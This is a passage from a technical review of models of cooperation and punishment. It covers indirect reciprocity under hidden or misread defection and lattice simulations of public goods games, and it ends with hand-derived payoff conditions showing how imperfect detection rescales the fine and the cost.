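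|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.50 | none |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 | none |

Heavier fines widen the useful range when the only errors are missed defections, but eliminate it when innocent players can get a bad reputation. This explains why the two papers disagree, since every error Murase adds favours defectors, whereas in the 2009 model the same error rate also gives a bad reputation to players who helped.

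Murase's general model includes errors in both reputations and detection, and the deterrent then depends on the product sq. He holds this product at 0.5 and varies s and q. With b = 1.5, h = 1, f = 2 and c = 1, refusing norms fail and punishing norms are stable throughout. The average payoff is −0.28 when most of the error lies in reputations (s = 0.56, q = 0.9), −0.01 when reputations and detection are equally accurate, and 0.33 when most of the error lies in detection (s = 0.9, q = 0.56).

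Ohtsuki and colleagues note that a population may be stuck with a stable but inefficient norm for a long time. They also simulated two groups with different norms, whose members could compare payoffs and move between groups. The group with the more efficient norm soon won.

### Other gaps in what people know

Hidden defection is one of several ways information can fail. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* analyses two more and compares five in all. In the table, p is the probability that the failure does not occur, except for wrong reputations, where p stands for s. The last column gives the average payoff under a punishing norm at p = 0.9, with b = 2, h = 1, f = 2 and c = 0.5.

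| What goes wrong | Refusing norm stable if | Punishing norm stable if | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the act, and the donor's old reputation stands | b > h | b + f > max(h, c) | 1 |
| Nobody knows the recipient's reputation | pb > h | p(b + f) > max(h, c) | 1 |
| People take a refusal for help | pb > h | p(b + f) > h and b + f > c | 1 |
| The population assigns the wrong reputation | pb > h | p(b + f) > max(h, c) | 0.83 |
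| A donor means to help but fails | pb > h | pb + f > max(h, c) | 0.59 |

Unseen acts make no difference as long as players stay in the population long enough for their reputations to reflect how they act. If people see only half of all acts, a defector escapes notice half the time, but a bad reputation lasts twice as long because its owner has half as many chances to repair it, and the two effects cancel exactly. Misread acts do make a difference, because a refusal mistaken for help earns the donor a good reputation.

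The norms that sustain full cooperation treat a recipient whose reputation is unknown as good. Here the cost of punishing does depend on p, because a donor who fails to punish may later meet someone who does not know about that failure. With c = 2 in the earlier example, punishment would not help.

Of the errors in the table, failures to help do the most damage, because the population then punishes players who meant to help. Punishment is generally useful when the error leaves cooperation intact, so that the population rarely has to punish anyone.

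*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* extends the analysis to errors of any size and to norms that also consider the donor's own reputation. For two of the leading eight, the effects of the errors multiply. If one refusal in ten is mistaken for help, one attempt to help in ten fails and the population misassigns one reputation in ten, b must exceed 1.54h instead of h. Some norms tolerate errors better because they make a bad reputation harder to shed, so defecting does more harm to the defector even without a fine. Norms with punishment fall into several classes, and the more lenient ones need a larger fine. If a bad donor can recover its reputation without helping anyone, the condition when errors are very rare tightens from b + f > max(h, c) to b + f > max(2h, h + c).

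### What punishers gain from their reputation

A punisher in these models earns more than a plain cooperator only when there are bad recipients to deal with. With b = 3, h = 1, f = 2 and c = 1 again, if the population misassigns 1% of reputations, a player who stopped keeping track and helped everyone would treat one recipient in a hundred wrongly and lose about 0.05 per turn as donor. If the watching fee were higher than that, the player would do better to stop.

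In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, Sasaki and Uchida (2026) also find that a small cost of tracking reputations lets plain cooperators displace players who help the good and punish the bad. They then add a rule that anyone who has just received help must help the next person, whatever that person's reputation. Punishers with this rule settle into a stable mixture with defectors, which survives a modest tracking cost. The defectors protect the punishers because plain cooperators who help defectors get a bad reputation and are fined. Without punishment, players with this rule make up (b − 2h)/(b − h) of the mixture, or half when b = 3 and h = 1. Punishment raises their share, and it can also raise the average payoff if its cost is low enough and the fine is large enough. The model has no errors in assigning reputations, so it does not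 show how hidden defections would affect the mixture.

### How a punishing norm could begin

Murase's conditions ensure only that a lone deviant does worse in a population that already follows the norm. They include no counterpart to z*, the share that punishers must exceed to beat defectors. Ozaki and Ihara (2025), in *Coevolution of Third-Party Punishment and Punishment Reputation Dependency*, calculate such a share for a version of image scoring in which punishing a defector earns a good reputation. In one of their examples, b = 15, h = c = 10 and f = 20, and each generation plays ten rounds on average. Players who only refuse to help bad recipients need about 89% of the population to beat defectors. Those who also punish need about 48%, so they still cannot spread when rare.

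Ozaki and Ihara also simulated 100 individuals over 100,000 generations. Both punishment and esteem for punishers could evolve, and 5% of attempts to help failed. The population moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Punishment combined with esteem for punishers made cooperation emerge considerably sooner but did not make it last longer. It may even have hastened the collapse of cooperation, since punishers also fined people who had failed to help by accident. Murase conjectures that punishing norms may first arise where watching others is costly and error-prone.

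All these results also depend on players agreeing about one another. When each player forms a private opinion, fewer observations lead to more disagreement. If opinions become completely independent, no norm shared by the whole population can keep cooperation stable, according to earlier work cited in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*.

Finally, partners in these models meet at random, unlike on a lattice. Players in the basic lattice models also have no memory of who punished, though variants such as Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund's model add reputation. In the basic models, neighbours treat a punisher no better than a plain cooperator, and a defector does not lose b when recognised. The fine must therefore deter defection without help from reputation, and any advantage punishers have over plain cooperators must come from their positions on the lattice.

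## Lattice simulations in which every defector is seen

Punishers can persist on a lattice without reputational rewards. The simulations that showed this assume that a punisher detects every defector in its groups (q = 1), so their phase diagrams are the benchmark for simulations with imperfect detection.

### Groups of three

In *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games*, Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2003) let neighbours play in groups of three. Hauert (2007) goes through the results in *Reward & Punishment*, a tutorial with interactive simulations.

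Without punishment, plain cooperators and defectors coexist once r is high enough. At r = 2.2, where contributors in a well-mixed population would quickly disappear, clusters of them survive among the defectors. Punishment lowers the value of r at which contributors can survive, but it also ends this coexistence. The grid ends up with either defectors only or a frozen pattern of plain cooperators and punishers, depending on how many players start with each strategy and where they are placed. Close to the threshold, the outcome on a small grid depends on chance, and defectors usually seem to be winning until the contributors catch up. Punishing defectors soon vanish because they do especially badly next to each other.

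Punishers can be a minority in the frozen pattern. As r increases, plain cooperators displace defectors more effectively on their own, and fewer punishers remain. Plain cooperators can reach 80% of the population.

In a further version of the model, punishers still catch every defector, but players may learn who punishes. In Hauert's example, a player has a 10% chance of learning whether its two partners punish, and a contributor who learns that neither does keeps its contribution. Groups of plain cooperators therefore lose some contributions that a group with a punisher would receive. This breaks the tie between cooperators and punishers, and punishers dominate at most values of r. They can even enforce contributions that cost more than they return. Hauert notes the irony that players who are more willing to exploit one another produce a more cooperative population.

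### Groups of five on the square lattice

Later work mostly uses the square lattice with groups of five. In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing and colleagues combined plain cooperators and defectors with one punishing strategy at a time, on grids of 400 to 3,000 players a side. Each simulation ran for up to a million iterations, and they averaged the results of 5 to 30 runs. *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, also by Helbing and colleagues, let all four strategies compete on grids of 200 to 1,200 players a side for up to ten million iterations. Both studies used K = 0.5 and started with equal numbers of each strategy scattered at random over the grid.

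Without punishment, plain cooperators survive on this lattice when r exceeds 3.74 and take over when it exceeds 5.49. In a well-mixed population, both changes happen at r = 5. The lattice therefore helps cooperators when r is between 3.74 and 5, but it lets some defectors persist when r is between 5 and 5.49, even though cooperators then get back more than they put in. Defectors persist because players copy neighbours who earn more than they do, and within any one group a defector always earns more than a cooperator.

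At r = 3.8, plain cooperators and defectors coexist without punishment, with about two defectors for every cooperator. Helbing and colleagues added punishers with c = 0.1 and gradually raised the fine f. At small fines, the punishers died out, leaving the same mix of cooperators and defectors. At a certain fine, plain cooperators abruptly vanished and punishers took their place alongside the defectors. As the fine rose further, the defectors' share fell gradually, reaching zero at f ≈ 0.326. Just below that value, their share is proportional to (0.326 − f) raised to the power 0.584, so halving the distance to the critical fine removes about a third of the remaining defectors.

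Punishers won on the lattice after starting with a third of the grid. In a well-mixed population with the same fine and cost, their starting share would have to exceed (d + c)/(f + c) = 0.80.

At r = 3.8, punishers and defectors coexist only if the punishment cost c is below about 0.65. Above that, raising the fine shifts the grid directly from a mix of plain cooperators and defectors to punishers alone. However high the cost, there is a fine at which punishers win. The table shows how the pattern changes with r at moderate costs. The limit for r = 3.5 comes from Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations*.

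| r | Survivors without punishment | Survivors as the fine rises | Cost below which punishers and defectors can coexist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | defectors | defectors, then punishers | none |
| 3.5 | defectors | defectors, then both, then punishers | 0.51 |
| 3.8 | plain cooperators and defectors | plain cooperators and defectors, then punishers and defectors, then punishers | 0.65 |

These results give a first estimate of what happens when punishers miss some defectors. At r = 3.8, f = 0.6 and c = 0.2, punishers who catch every defector should take over, since they do so at f = c = 0.6 even when r is only 3.5. If they catch half the defectors and pay per catch, their average payoffs are those of a game with f = 0.3 and c = 0.1. That fine is below 0.326, so some defectors should survive. If they pay for every attempt, the equivalent game has f = 0.3 and c = 0.2. Helbing and colleagues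 simulated this case and found that punishers and defectors coexisted while plain cooperators died out. The estimate therefore suggests that poor detection brings back defectors but not second-order free-riders. Because it uses average payoffs, random misses could change the result.

### How punishers escape plain cooperators

The four-strategy study by Helbing and colleagues shows the process step by step in a run with r = 4.4 and f = c = 0.1. In a well-mixed population, these punishers should fail whatever their share, because the net cost of contributing, 0.12, exceeds the fine.

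The run started from a random arrangement, which resembles a well-mixed population because nearly every contributor has defectors as neighbors. After 10 iterations, defectors were in the majority. The surviving contributors were in small clusters, where they benefited from one another's contributions. After 100 iterations, punishing defectors had almost disappeared and plain cooperators were the most common strategy.

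Plain cooperators and punishers share these islands at first. Inside an island, away from any defector, the two copy each other at random and gradually sort into separate patches. Because the islands are small, each soon holds only one strategy. By iteration 500, defectors separated the patches of plain cooperators from the patches of punishers.

From then on, each contributing strategy faced the defectors separately, so plain cooperators no longer benefited from neighbouring punishers who deterred defectors. Without punishers, plain cooperators could have coexisted with defectors at r = 4.4, but punishers did better against defectors and took over the sites that plain cooperators lost. Punishers could therefore displace plain cooperators without earning more than a plain cooperator would in the same position. By iteration 2,000, no plain cooperators remained, and a few defectors survived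 among a large majority of punishers.

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) helps to explain why such a small fine can be enough. It derives equations for networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours, k, and payoffs only slightly affect copying. A player's neighbour has the same strategy with a probability of at least 1/(k − 1), however rare the strategy is. With four neighbours, a third of even a very rare punisher's neighbours are therefore punishers on average, while in a well-mixed population this share would be close to zero. The equations give a threshold strength of punishment above which either defectors die out or the strategies follow one another in a cycle.

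Clustering also explains why punishers and defectors can coexist over a range of fines, not only at the exact fine where the two earn the same along their border. When the fine changes, the patches change size and shape, which changes how many allies and opponents each player on the border has. This partly offsets the change in payoffs.

Helbing and colleagues checked whether the result depends on the square lattice. Punishers also displaced plain cooperators in groups of 9, 13, 21 and 25. The outcome was similar when the researchers rewired 99% of the links at random, leaving every player with four neighbours. The important condition is that each player has a few fixed partners. In very large groups, where everybody interacts with everybody else, the researchers expect defectors to win, as in a well-mixed population.

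### When the last defector has gone

With a high enough fine, defectors die out before plain cooperators do. Punishers and plain cooperators then copy each other at random, a slow process that physicists call the voter model. Patches of each strategy merge ever more slowly, so the two can seem to coexist permanently.

Helbing and colleagues say that punishers eventually win because they are in the majority by the time the defectors disappear. A majority makes this outcome likely but not certain. Random copying favours neither punishers nor the remaining cooperators, so on average their shares do not change, and on a finite grid each strategy's chance of winning equals its share when the defectors disappear. Punishers win reliably only if something gives them an advantage.

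Rare mutations can help punishers replace plain cooperators. In *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness*, Helbing and colleagues started a 1,600 × 1,600 grid with 60% punishers and 40% plain cooperators, and compared runs with and without random changes of strategy. The mutation rate was one in a million, or two or three players per iteration. Without mutations, the shares hardly changed in 10,000 iterations. With mutations, a defector occasionally appeared among the plain cooperators and its strategy spread, because r was too low for plain cooperators to resist. Defectors became common for a while, but punishers then displaced them, and the defectors' share was negligible once punishers held most of the grid.

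Too many mutations have the opposite effect, because they break up the clusters. With r = 3.5 and f = c = 0.6, punishers remained dominant up to a mutation rate of about 0.001, but at around 0.01 defectors took over almost the whole grid. The mutation rate at which this happens depends on the fine and cost, and punishers tolerate more mutations when the fine is higher. Cui and Wu studied a different game, but their mutation rate of 0.01 is in the range that can decide the outcome in this one. Frequent mutation harms punishers on a lattice, whereas it could help them in the well-mixed game of Hauert and colleagues.

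### Punishers who do not contribute

Punishing defectors never earn more than ordinary defectors in the same position, but they can survive on the lattice, and under some conditions they raise the level of cooperation.

In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing and colleagues simulated punishing defectors alongside plain cooperators and ordinary defectors at r = 3.8. In a run with f = 0.6 and c = 0.05, ordinary defectors did best at first because they had no punishment costs. Later, mixed areas of plain cooperators and punishing defectors formed and spread in a nearly constant ratio. Neither could have kept spreading alone, because the punishing defectors lived off the cooperators' contributions and the cooperators relied on them to keep ordinary defectors away.

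The arrangement works only if punishment costs less than about 0.095, and this limit falls as r rises, reaching zero near r = 4.7. It also fails if the fine is too high. Punishing defectors fine one another, so heavier fines reduce their numbers until too few remain to suppress ordinary defectors. At c = 0.01, ordinary defectors returned when the fine exceeded 2.17, and above 3.88 the punishing defectors were gone and the grid looked the same as with no punishment. With punishers who contribute, a higher fine never reduced cooperation in this study.

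When all four strategies compete, punishing defectors usually vanish early, except in a small region of low costs, below about 0.013 at r = 3.5. In a run with f = 0.12 and c = 0.005, after 250 iterations ordinary defectors had eliminated the plain cooperators and were in the majority. Punishers and punishing defectors, standing together, slowly drove the ordinary defectors back, and after 12,000 iterations only the two punishing strategies were left. The punishing defectors helped the punishers survive, even though they also exploited them. Unlike those in Cui and Wu's model, these punishing defectors cannot hide.

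### Paying into a fund

Pool punishers pay into a fund whether or not there is anyone to punish. In *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, Szolnoki and colleagues fined a defector if its group contained at least one pool punisher, and additional pool punishers did not increase the fine. They did not divide fines or costs by G − 1.

Because of this permanent cost, pool punishers always die out on a grid that they share only with plain cooperators. They can survive if defectors are also present, because plain cooperators replace pool punishers, defectors replace plain cooperators, and pool punishers replace defectors, as in rock-paper-scissors.

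At r = 2 and a cost of 0.01, as the fine rose, pool punishers first coexisted with defectors and then took over. At still higher fines, plain cooperators returned and all three strategies persisted in a cycle. Within the cycle, a higher fine reduced the share of pool punishers because it weakened the defectors that held back plain cooperators, which then displaced more pool punishers.

At r = 3.8 and a cost of 0.1, pool punishers replaced plain cooperators only over a limited range of fines. Above that range the plain cooperators returned, and at still higher fines the pool punishers disappeared. Individual punishers do better at high fines, because a large enough fine always lets them eliminate the defectors.

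In *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki and colleagues put individual punishers and pool punishers, who punish through a shared fund, on the same grid. When an individual punisher's fine and cost for each defector were as large as the fund's, pool punishers died out at every fine and cost studied. When each was a quarter as large, pool punishers could survive, but at r = 3.8 only if the cost was below about 0.025. At a cost of 0.005, as the fine rose, individual punishers first replaced plain cooperators, then pool punishers replaced individual punishers. At higher fines both kinds of punisher coexisted with defectors, and at still higher fines individual punishers won. Pool punishers have an advantage in small islands surrounded by defectors, where a single pool punisher imposes the whole fine.

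Individual punishers can also undermine pool punishers, even when they are too weak to beat defectors themselves. At r = 2 and a cost of 0.1, individual punishers could beat defectors if the fine exceeded 0.978. Just below that fine, a sufficiently large block of pool punishers could displace the defectors, but not if the block contained even one plain cooperator or individual punisher. That player's strategy spread through the block because it did not contribute to the fund, and defectors then took over.

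Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, modelled a single population-wide fund that fines defectors and plain cooperators wherever they are. A punisher therefore earns more than a plain cooperator exactly when the fine for not supporting the fund exceeds the payment into it. Perc set this payment to 1 and fined plain cooperators half as much as defectors, which puts the threshold at a fine of 2 on defectors. With r = 4, plain cooperators displaced punishers when the fine on defectors was 1.99, and punishers displaced plain cooperators when it was 2.01. The two runs looked alike for the first hundred iterations.

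Perc also tracked the fund's balance, meaning whether the punishers' payments covered the cost of punishing everyone who deserved it. The balance was positive only where plain cooperators had died out, although up to half the grid could still be defectors. Szolnoki and colleagues found pool punishers who survived without fining plain cooperators, but in their model the fund imposes fines no matter how much money it takes in.

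These funds detect every defector. If a fund missed some, its members would still pay the same amount while the average fine fell, as with individual punishers who pay for every attempt. Pool punishers already survive only at low costs when r is 3.8, so they would tolerate fewer missed defectors than punishers who pay only when they catch one.

### Grid size, costs, noise and starting positions

Researchers infer phase diagrams from finite runs, and the inference can fail in several ways.

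Hauert's tutorial describes two possible final states, depending on the initial conditions, but Helbing and colleagues state that on a large enough lattice the long-run shares do not depend on the initial conditions. Grid size may account for part of the difference. In *Symbiotic behaviour in the Public Goods Game with altruistic punishment* (Flores, Fernandes and colleagues, 2020), simulations on grids of 100 a side ended with either no defectors or only defectors over a range of fines. Defectors invaded all the small clusters of punishers, but any cluster that reached a critical size grew until it covered the grid. A larger grid contains more clusters, so one is more likely to reach that size.

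Szolnoki and colleagues found a case that a larger grid does not settle, at r = 2 and a cost of 0.8 for each defector (c = 3.2). With fines between about 1.0 and 1.5 (f between 4 and 6), most runs on grids smaller than 400 a side ended with defectors only. Punishers won more often as the grid grew, but replacing one player on the border between the two with a plain cooperator could reverse their advance, and defectors then took the whole grid. At such high costs and fines, punishers and defectors on the border both lose heavily, and a player there does better by contributing without punishing. Plain cooperators therefore spread along the border in a layer one player thick and separate the punishers from the defectors they were fining. Defectors then advance through the layer. A rare mutation can change the winner here, whereas in the study by Helbing and colleagues it only made the same strategy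 win sooner.

Plain cooperators can also help punishers survive. Flores and colleagues set the fine equal to the cost and had each player collect a payoff from one group instead of five. For r between about 3 and 4.75 and a cost above 1 per defector (c above 4), punishers alone lost to defectors, as did plain cooperators alone over most of that range. When both were present, they survived in mixed arrangements. Whether plain cooperators help or harm punishers depends on r as well as on the cost of punishing.

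Seemingly minor design choices also move the thresholds. In the one-group version, plain cooperators without punishers needed r of about 4.5 to survive, compared with 3.74 when each player takes part in five groups. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) varied the noise K between 0.05 and 0.5 and found that the critical fines shifted but the ranking of the strategies stayed the same. The equations of Wang and colleagues describe the case of very large K, yet they qualitatively reproduce the phase diagrams from low-noise simulations. This is good evidence that noise alone does not produce the punishers' success, though it does not determine the critical fine.

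Fewer studies change the update rule. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) replaced imitation with births and deaths. Players with low scores were more likely to die, and the offspring of a randomly chosen player filled the empty site. Contributions could vary in size, and players punished anyone whose contribution fell below their own threshold. On the lattice, strict punishment raised cooperation more than penalties that grew with the offence. Punishment can therefore raise cooperation on a lattice without imitation, but the study does not test whether the critical values found by Helbing and colleagues hold under this rule.

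Researchers also disagree about how to start a simulation. Lee and colleagues compared random arrangements with blocks of 20 × 20 players on a 1,200 × 1,200 grid, and the strategies' shares still differed after 100,000 iterations. They recommend a random start with a mutation rate of one in a million. Szolnoki and colleagues found cases in which even a 7,200 × 7,200 grid did not reach the most stable state from a random start, and they prefer to build large blocks of each candidate outcome and see which one spreads. Mutations may not replace this method. One of the cycles with pool punishers at r = 3.5 appears when the researchers insert a block of plain cooperators, for example 10 × 10, and isolated mutants would rarely form such a block.

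The long-run state may come too late to matter. In the run with r = 4.4, defectors led after 10 rounds of imitation and plain cooperators led after 100, but the outcome was clear only after about 2,000. A community whose members revise their behaviour a few dozen times would still be in the early stage, when punishers do poorly.

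## Calculations at the border between punishers and defectors

One can find how the detection probability changes these phase diagrams by comparing by hand the payoffs of a neighbouring punisher and defector. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this old method for a prisoner's dilemma in which each player has eight neighbours and copies whoever earns most nearby. Mutual cooperation pays 1 per neighbour, and defecting against a cooperator pays b. On a straight border, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite has three and earns 3b. Cooperators advance if b is below 5/3. Defectors advance if b is above 8/3, because they then earn more than cooperators in the interior. Between those values the border stands still. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) still uses the difference between the border cooperator's and defector's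 payoffs to measure how fast a block of cooperators grows.

The count takes longer in the public goods game because each player earns from five groups. The thresholds below that contain q are derived here from average payoffs and are not published results.

### A straight border

Let punishers fill the left half of the grid and defectors the right half. For a punisher and a defector who face each other across the border, the table lists the members of each player's five groups, including the player itself.

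| Group centred on | Front punisher's groups | Front defector's groups |
|---|---|---|
| the player itself | 4 punishers, 1 defector | 1 punisher, 4 defectors |
| the neighbour behind it | 5 punishers | 5 defectors |
| each of the two neighbours beside it | 4 punishers, 1 defector | 1 punisher, 4 defectors |
| the neighbour across the border | 1 punisher, 4 defectors | 4 punishers, 1 defector |
| Total | 18 punishers, 7 defectors | 7 punishers, 18 defectors |

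Each contribution is worth r/5 to every member of the group. The front punisher collects 18 of these shares, makes five contributions and meets a defector seven times, at an average cost of qc/4 each time. The front defector collects seven shares and meets a punisher seven times. Their payoffs are

- front punisher: 3.6r − 5 − 1.75qc
- front defector: 1.4r − 1.75qf

so the punisher leads when

2.2r − 5 + 1.75q(f − c) > 0.

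*Cooperation in regular lattices* (Flores, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) gives a quicker way to count, weighting each contributor by the number of groups it shares with the player: 5 for the player itself, 2 for nearest and diagonal neighbours, and 1 for players two steps away in a straight line. This also gives 18 and 7. Without punishment, the paper's formula shows that the two players earn the same at r = 25/11, or about 2.27, which agrees with the condition above.

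Above r = 2.27, contributors earn more than defectors at a straight border even if nobody punishes. At r = 2, they do so only if q(f − c) > 0.34, so with f = 1 and c = 0.2, punishers have to catch more than 43% of defectors. Because the detection probability q multiplies the difference between the fine f and the cost c, detection makes no difference here if the two are equal. If the cost exceeds the fine, better detection makes the punisher worse off relative to the defector.

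### A lone defector

Now put a single defector among punishers. Each of its five groups contains four punishers, so it earns 4r − 5qf. A neighbouring punisher shares two groups with it. That punisher collects 23 shares and meets the defector twice, so it earns 4.6r − 5 − 0.5qc. The neighbours do better than the defector if

q(f − 0.1c) > 1 − 0.12r.

At r = 3.8 the right-hand side is 0.544, so with f = 1 and c = 0.2, punishers have to catch more than 56% of defectors. The cost hardly affects this threshold because four neighbours share most of the punishing.

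In a well-mixed population with the same r, an average fine of 0.24 would be enough to make a lone defector do worse than the punishers. The fine must be higher on the lattice because the defector also lowers the payoffs of the neighbours who compare themselves with it. Each neighbour loses a share of the missing contribution in two groups, or 0.4r in total, which makes the defector look more successful. Wang and colleagues also find, in their equations for networks, that punishment needs a higher fine to start having an effect than in a well-mixed population.

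### Steps and corners

The straight-border condition underestimates the fine that punishers need in order to spread. At r = 2 and c = 0.1, with certain detection, it predicts that they spread when the fine is above 0.44, but Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó found in simulations that punishers beat defectors only above 0.978.

The main reason is that borders don't stay straight. In *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2015) started simulations from straight borders with punishers who acted only some of the time. Even the types that eventually lost gained a little ground at first, then began to lose once individual invasions had made the border irregular.

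In *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) present a calculation for an irregular border, where the punishers' territory extends one site further in some rows than in others. The defector in the angle of the resulting step touches two punishers. One is at the end of the outermost long row and has defectors on two sides, while the other has a defector on only one side. Chen and colleagues average the payoff differences between the defector and each of these punishers. In their model the punishers in a group share the cost of fining, and the result shows why a heavier fine can harm them. However, the formula predicts the critical value poorly. At r = 4 it predicts that punishers win at any fine below 4.8, but defectors won in the simulation with a fine of 2.

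The same average can be worked out for the game used here, where each punisher pays for its own catches. The exposed punisher leads the defector by r − 5 + 2.5q(f − c), and the sheltered one by 2r − 5 + 2.5qf − 1.25qc. On average, punishers lead if

2.5qf − 1.875qc > 5 − 1.5r.

At r = 2 and c = 0.1, this requires a fine above 0.88, much closer to the simulated value of 0.978. With f = 1 and c = 0.2, punishers would have to catch 94% of defectors, compared with 43% at a straight border.

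A punisher at the corner of a square cluster does even worse. It meets defectors 12 times and leads its neighbour by only 1.6r − 5 + 1.25qf − 3qc, so at r = 2 and c = 0.1 it needs a fine above 1.68. Cluster size matters because small clusters consist largely of corners, and it matters most when the punishment cost c is high. At r = 2 and c = 3.2, punishers on a straight side lead if the fine exceeds 3.5, but those at a corner lead only if it exceeds 9.1. With a fine between these values, a large cluster can grow while a small one shrinks. This would explain why Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó saw punishers win more often on larger grids at this r and c.

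Flores and colleagues directly measured how cluster size affects survival, though for cooperators that don't punish. At r = 4 and almost no noise, they placed one cluster in a grid of defectors. Clusters of up to three players always died out. Beyond that, the chance of survival rose with size up to a full 3 × 3 block, and adding more players raised it only slightly.

### Clusters of defectors

The lone-defector condition, by contrast, overestimates the fine needed to eliminate defectors. At r = 3.8 and c = 0.1, it requires a fine above 0.554, but defectors disappeared at 0.326 in the simulations by Helbing and colleagues. They died out even though a lone defector earns 1.14 more than its neighbours at that fine, so the neighbours tend to copy it.

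They die out because defectors who stand together have fewer contributors to exploit. After one neighbour has copied the defector, the pair spreads more easily to the sides than at the ends, which turns it into a compact block. Next to a 2 × 2 block of defectors, a punisher leads by

1.2r − 5 + 3.5qf − 1.25qc,

which at r = 3.8 and c = 0.1 is positive for any fine above 0.161. At a fine of 0.326 single defectors therefore multiply while blocks of four shrink. Defectors survive as long as their clusters send out new ones faster than punishers remove them, and neither pairwise condition can tell us where that balance lies. Flores and colleagues explain the coexistence of plain cooperators and defectors in much the same way, by expansions and invasions that happen at the same time.

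| r | c | Straight border | Stepped border | Lone defector | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.77 | punishers win above 0.978 |
| 3.5 | 0.2 | any | 0.05 | 0.60 | both survive at 0.25 and 0.40 |
| 3.8 | 0.1 | any | any | 0.55 | defectors vanish at 0.326 |

The middle columns give the fine above which punishers lead when detection is certain, and "any" means they lead even without a fine. The simulations in the second row are also by Helbing and colleagues. At low r, punishers struggle to gain ground at all, and the stepped border is the better guide. At higher r, they gain ground easily but may not eliminate the last defectors.

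Noise matters most for those last defectors. If players never copied anyone who earned less, a single remaining defector would survive any fine below 0.554 at r = 3.8 and c = 0.1, because every neighbour would earn less than it did. At K = 0.5, a defector that earns 1.14 more than a punisher still copies it with probability 0.09 when the two are compared, so small groups of defectors can die out by chance. Noise hurts cooperation, however, when contributors are struggling to survive. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found that in groups of five the lowest r at which plain cooperators can survive rises steadily with K.

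### Reading a phase diagram at a given detection probability

These conditions are too rough to predict the simulated thresholds. More usefully, the detection probability appears in all of them only as a multiplier of the fine or the cost, as it does in the payoffs for a single group. This holds for all four strategies and every possible arrangement of players.

**If every defector is equally likely to escape and punishers incur the cost only when they catch one, the outcome at cost c, fine f and detection probability q can be read from a phase diagram for certain detection at cost qc and fine qf.** On the diagram, the point moves straight towards the origin, to a fraction q of its original distance. The rule is derived from average payoffs and does not depend on the shape of the lattice. It also holds for the well-mixed threshold z*.

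When r = 3.8, c = 0.2 and f = 0.65, the fine under perfect detection is about twice what is needed to eliminate defectors. At q = 0.5, the effective values are c = 0.1 and f = 0.325. This fine is just below the critical value of 0.3262, so a few defectors should survive. Punishers would have to catch about 50.2% of defectors to eliminate them. Below this threshold, the defectors' share rises steeply as detection falls, and the power law that Helbing and colleagues fitted implies that lowering q from 0.50 to 0.49 should roughly triple it.

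The rule also works in reverse, so one simulation covers a family of games. Since punishers and defectors coexist at r = 3.8, c = 0.2 and f = 0.3, they should also coexist at c = 0.4 and f = 0.6 if punishers catch half the defectors, and at c = 1 and f = 1.5 if they catch a fifth.

Poor detection does not always harm punishers. An example is the one-group game that Flores and colleagues simulated in 2020, in which the fine equals the cost of punishing. Comparing payoffs at the sides and corners of clusters, they conclude that compact clusters of punishers can resist defectors if r/5 exceeds both 1 − 2γ and (1 + γ)/2, where γ is the fine per defector. At r = 4, both conditions hold for fines between 0.1 and 0.6. The simulated boundaries approach the calculated ones as noise falls.

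Suppose the fine and the cost in this game are both 0.9. Punishers who catch every defector are outside the range, because punishing costs those at the corners too much. If they caught only half the defectors, the rule would give an effective fine and cost of 0.45, which is inside the range. When the cost of fining is high, punishers may therefore survive because they miss some defectors.

A diagram also cannot show how a population reached its current state. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, peer punishment can produce hysteresis, in which cooperation persists below the critical point and defection persists above it. Where that happens, a population whose detection worsens and then recovers may not return to its former state at the same value of q.

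No published simulation appears to test the rule directly. The closest is the 2014 model by Chen and colleagues, which varies the probability that a contributor punishes. In that model, however, a single punisher is enough to impose the whole fine on every defector in the group, and those who punish share the cost. The average fine is therefore not proportional to the probability of punishing, so the rule does not apply. A simple direct test would be to run the game at r = 3.8 with c = 0.2, f = 0.65 and random misses half the time, and compare it with a run at c = 0.1 and f = 0.325 without misses.

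### Where the rule fails

The rule replaces random fines with their average. This is exact if players compare payoffs only after many rounds, and *Cooperation in spatial public good games depends on the locality effects* (Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) uses expected payoffs for this reason in its simulations of players on a ring. Using the average is also exact in the limit of very high noise, where the probability of copying is a linear function of payoffs, as in the equations of Wang and colleagues.

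In between, chance affects the outcome. The table covers a lone defector at r = 3.8 and K = 0.5, with an average fine qf of 0.325 and an average cost qc of 0.1. It gives the probability that a neighbouring punisher copies the defector if the two compare payoffs from a single round.

| How punishers miss defectors | Probability of copying the defector |
|---|---|
| Every fine equals the average | 0.91 |
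| Independent misses, q = 0.5, f = 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Independent misses, q = 0.1, f = 3.25 | 0.80 |
| All punishers make the same mistake, q = 0.5, f = 0.65 | 0.65 |

Random fines act like extra noise, which weakens the advantage of whichever player earns more on average. Here that is the defector, so punishers might eliminate defectors at a slightly lower fine than the rule suggests. The rule should work well when misses are independent and fines are moderate. It is less reliable when fines are rare and heavy, and least reliable when everybody misses the same defection, as in Murase's model.

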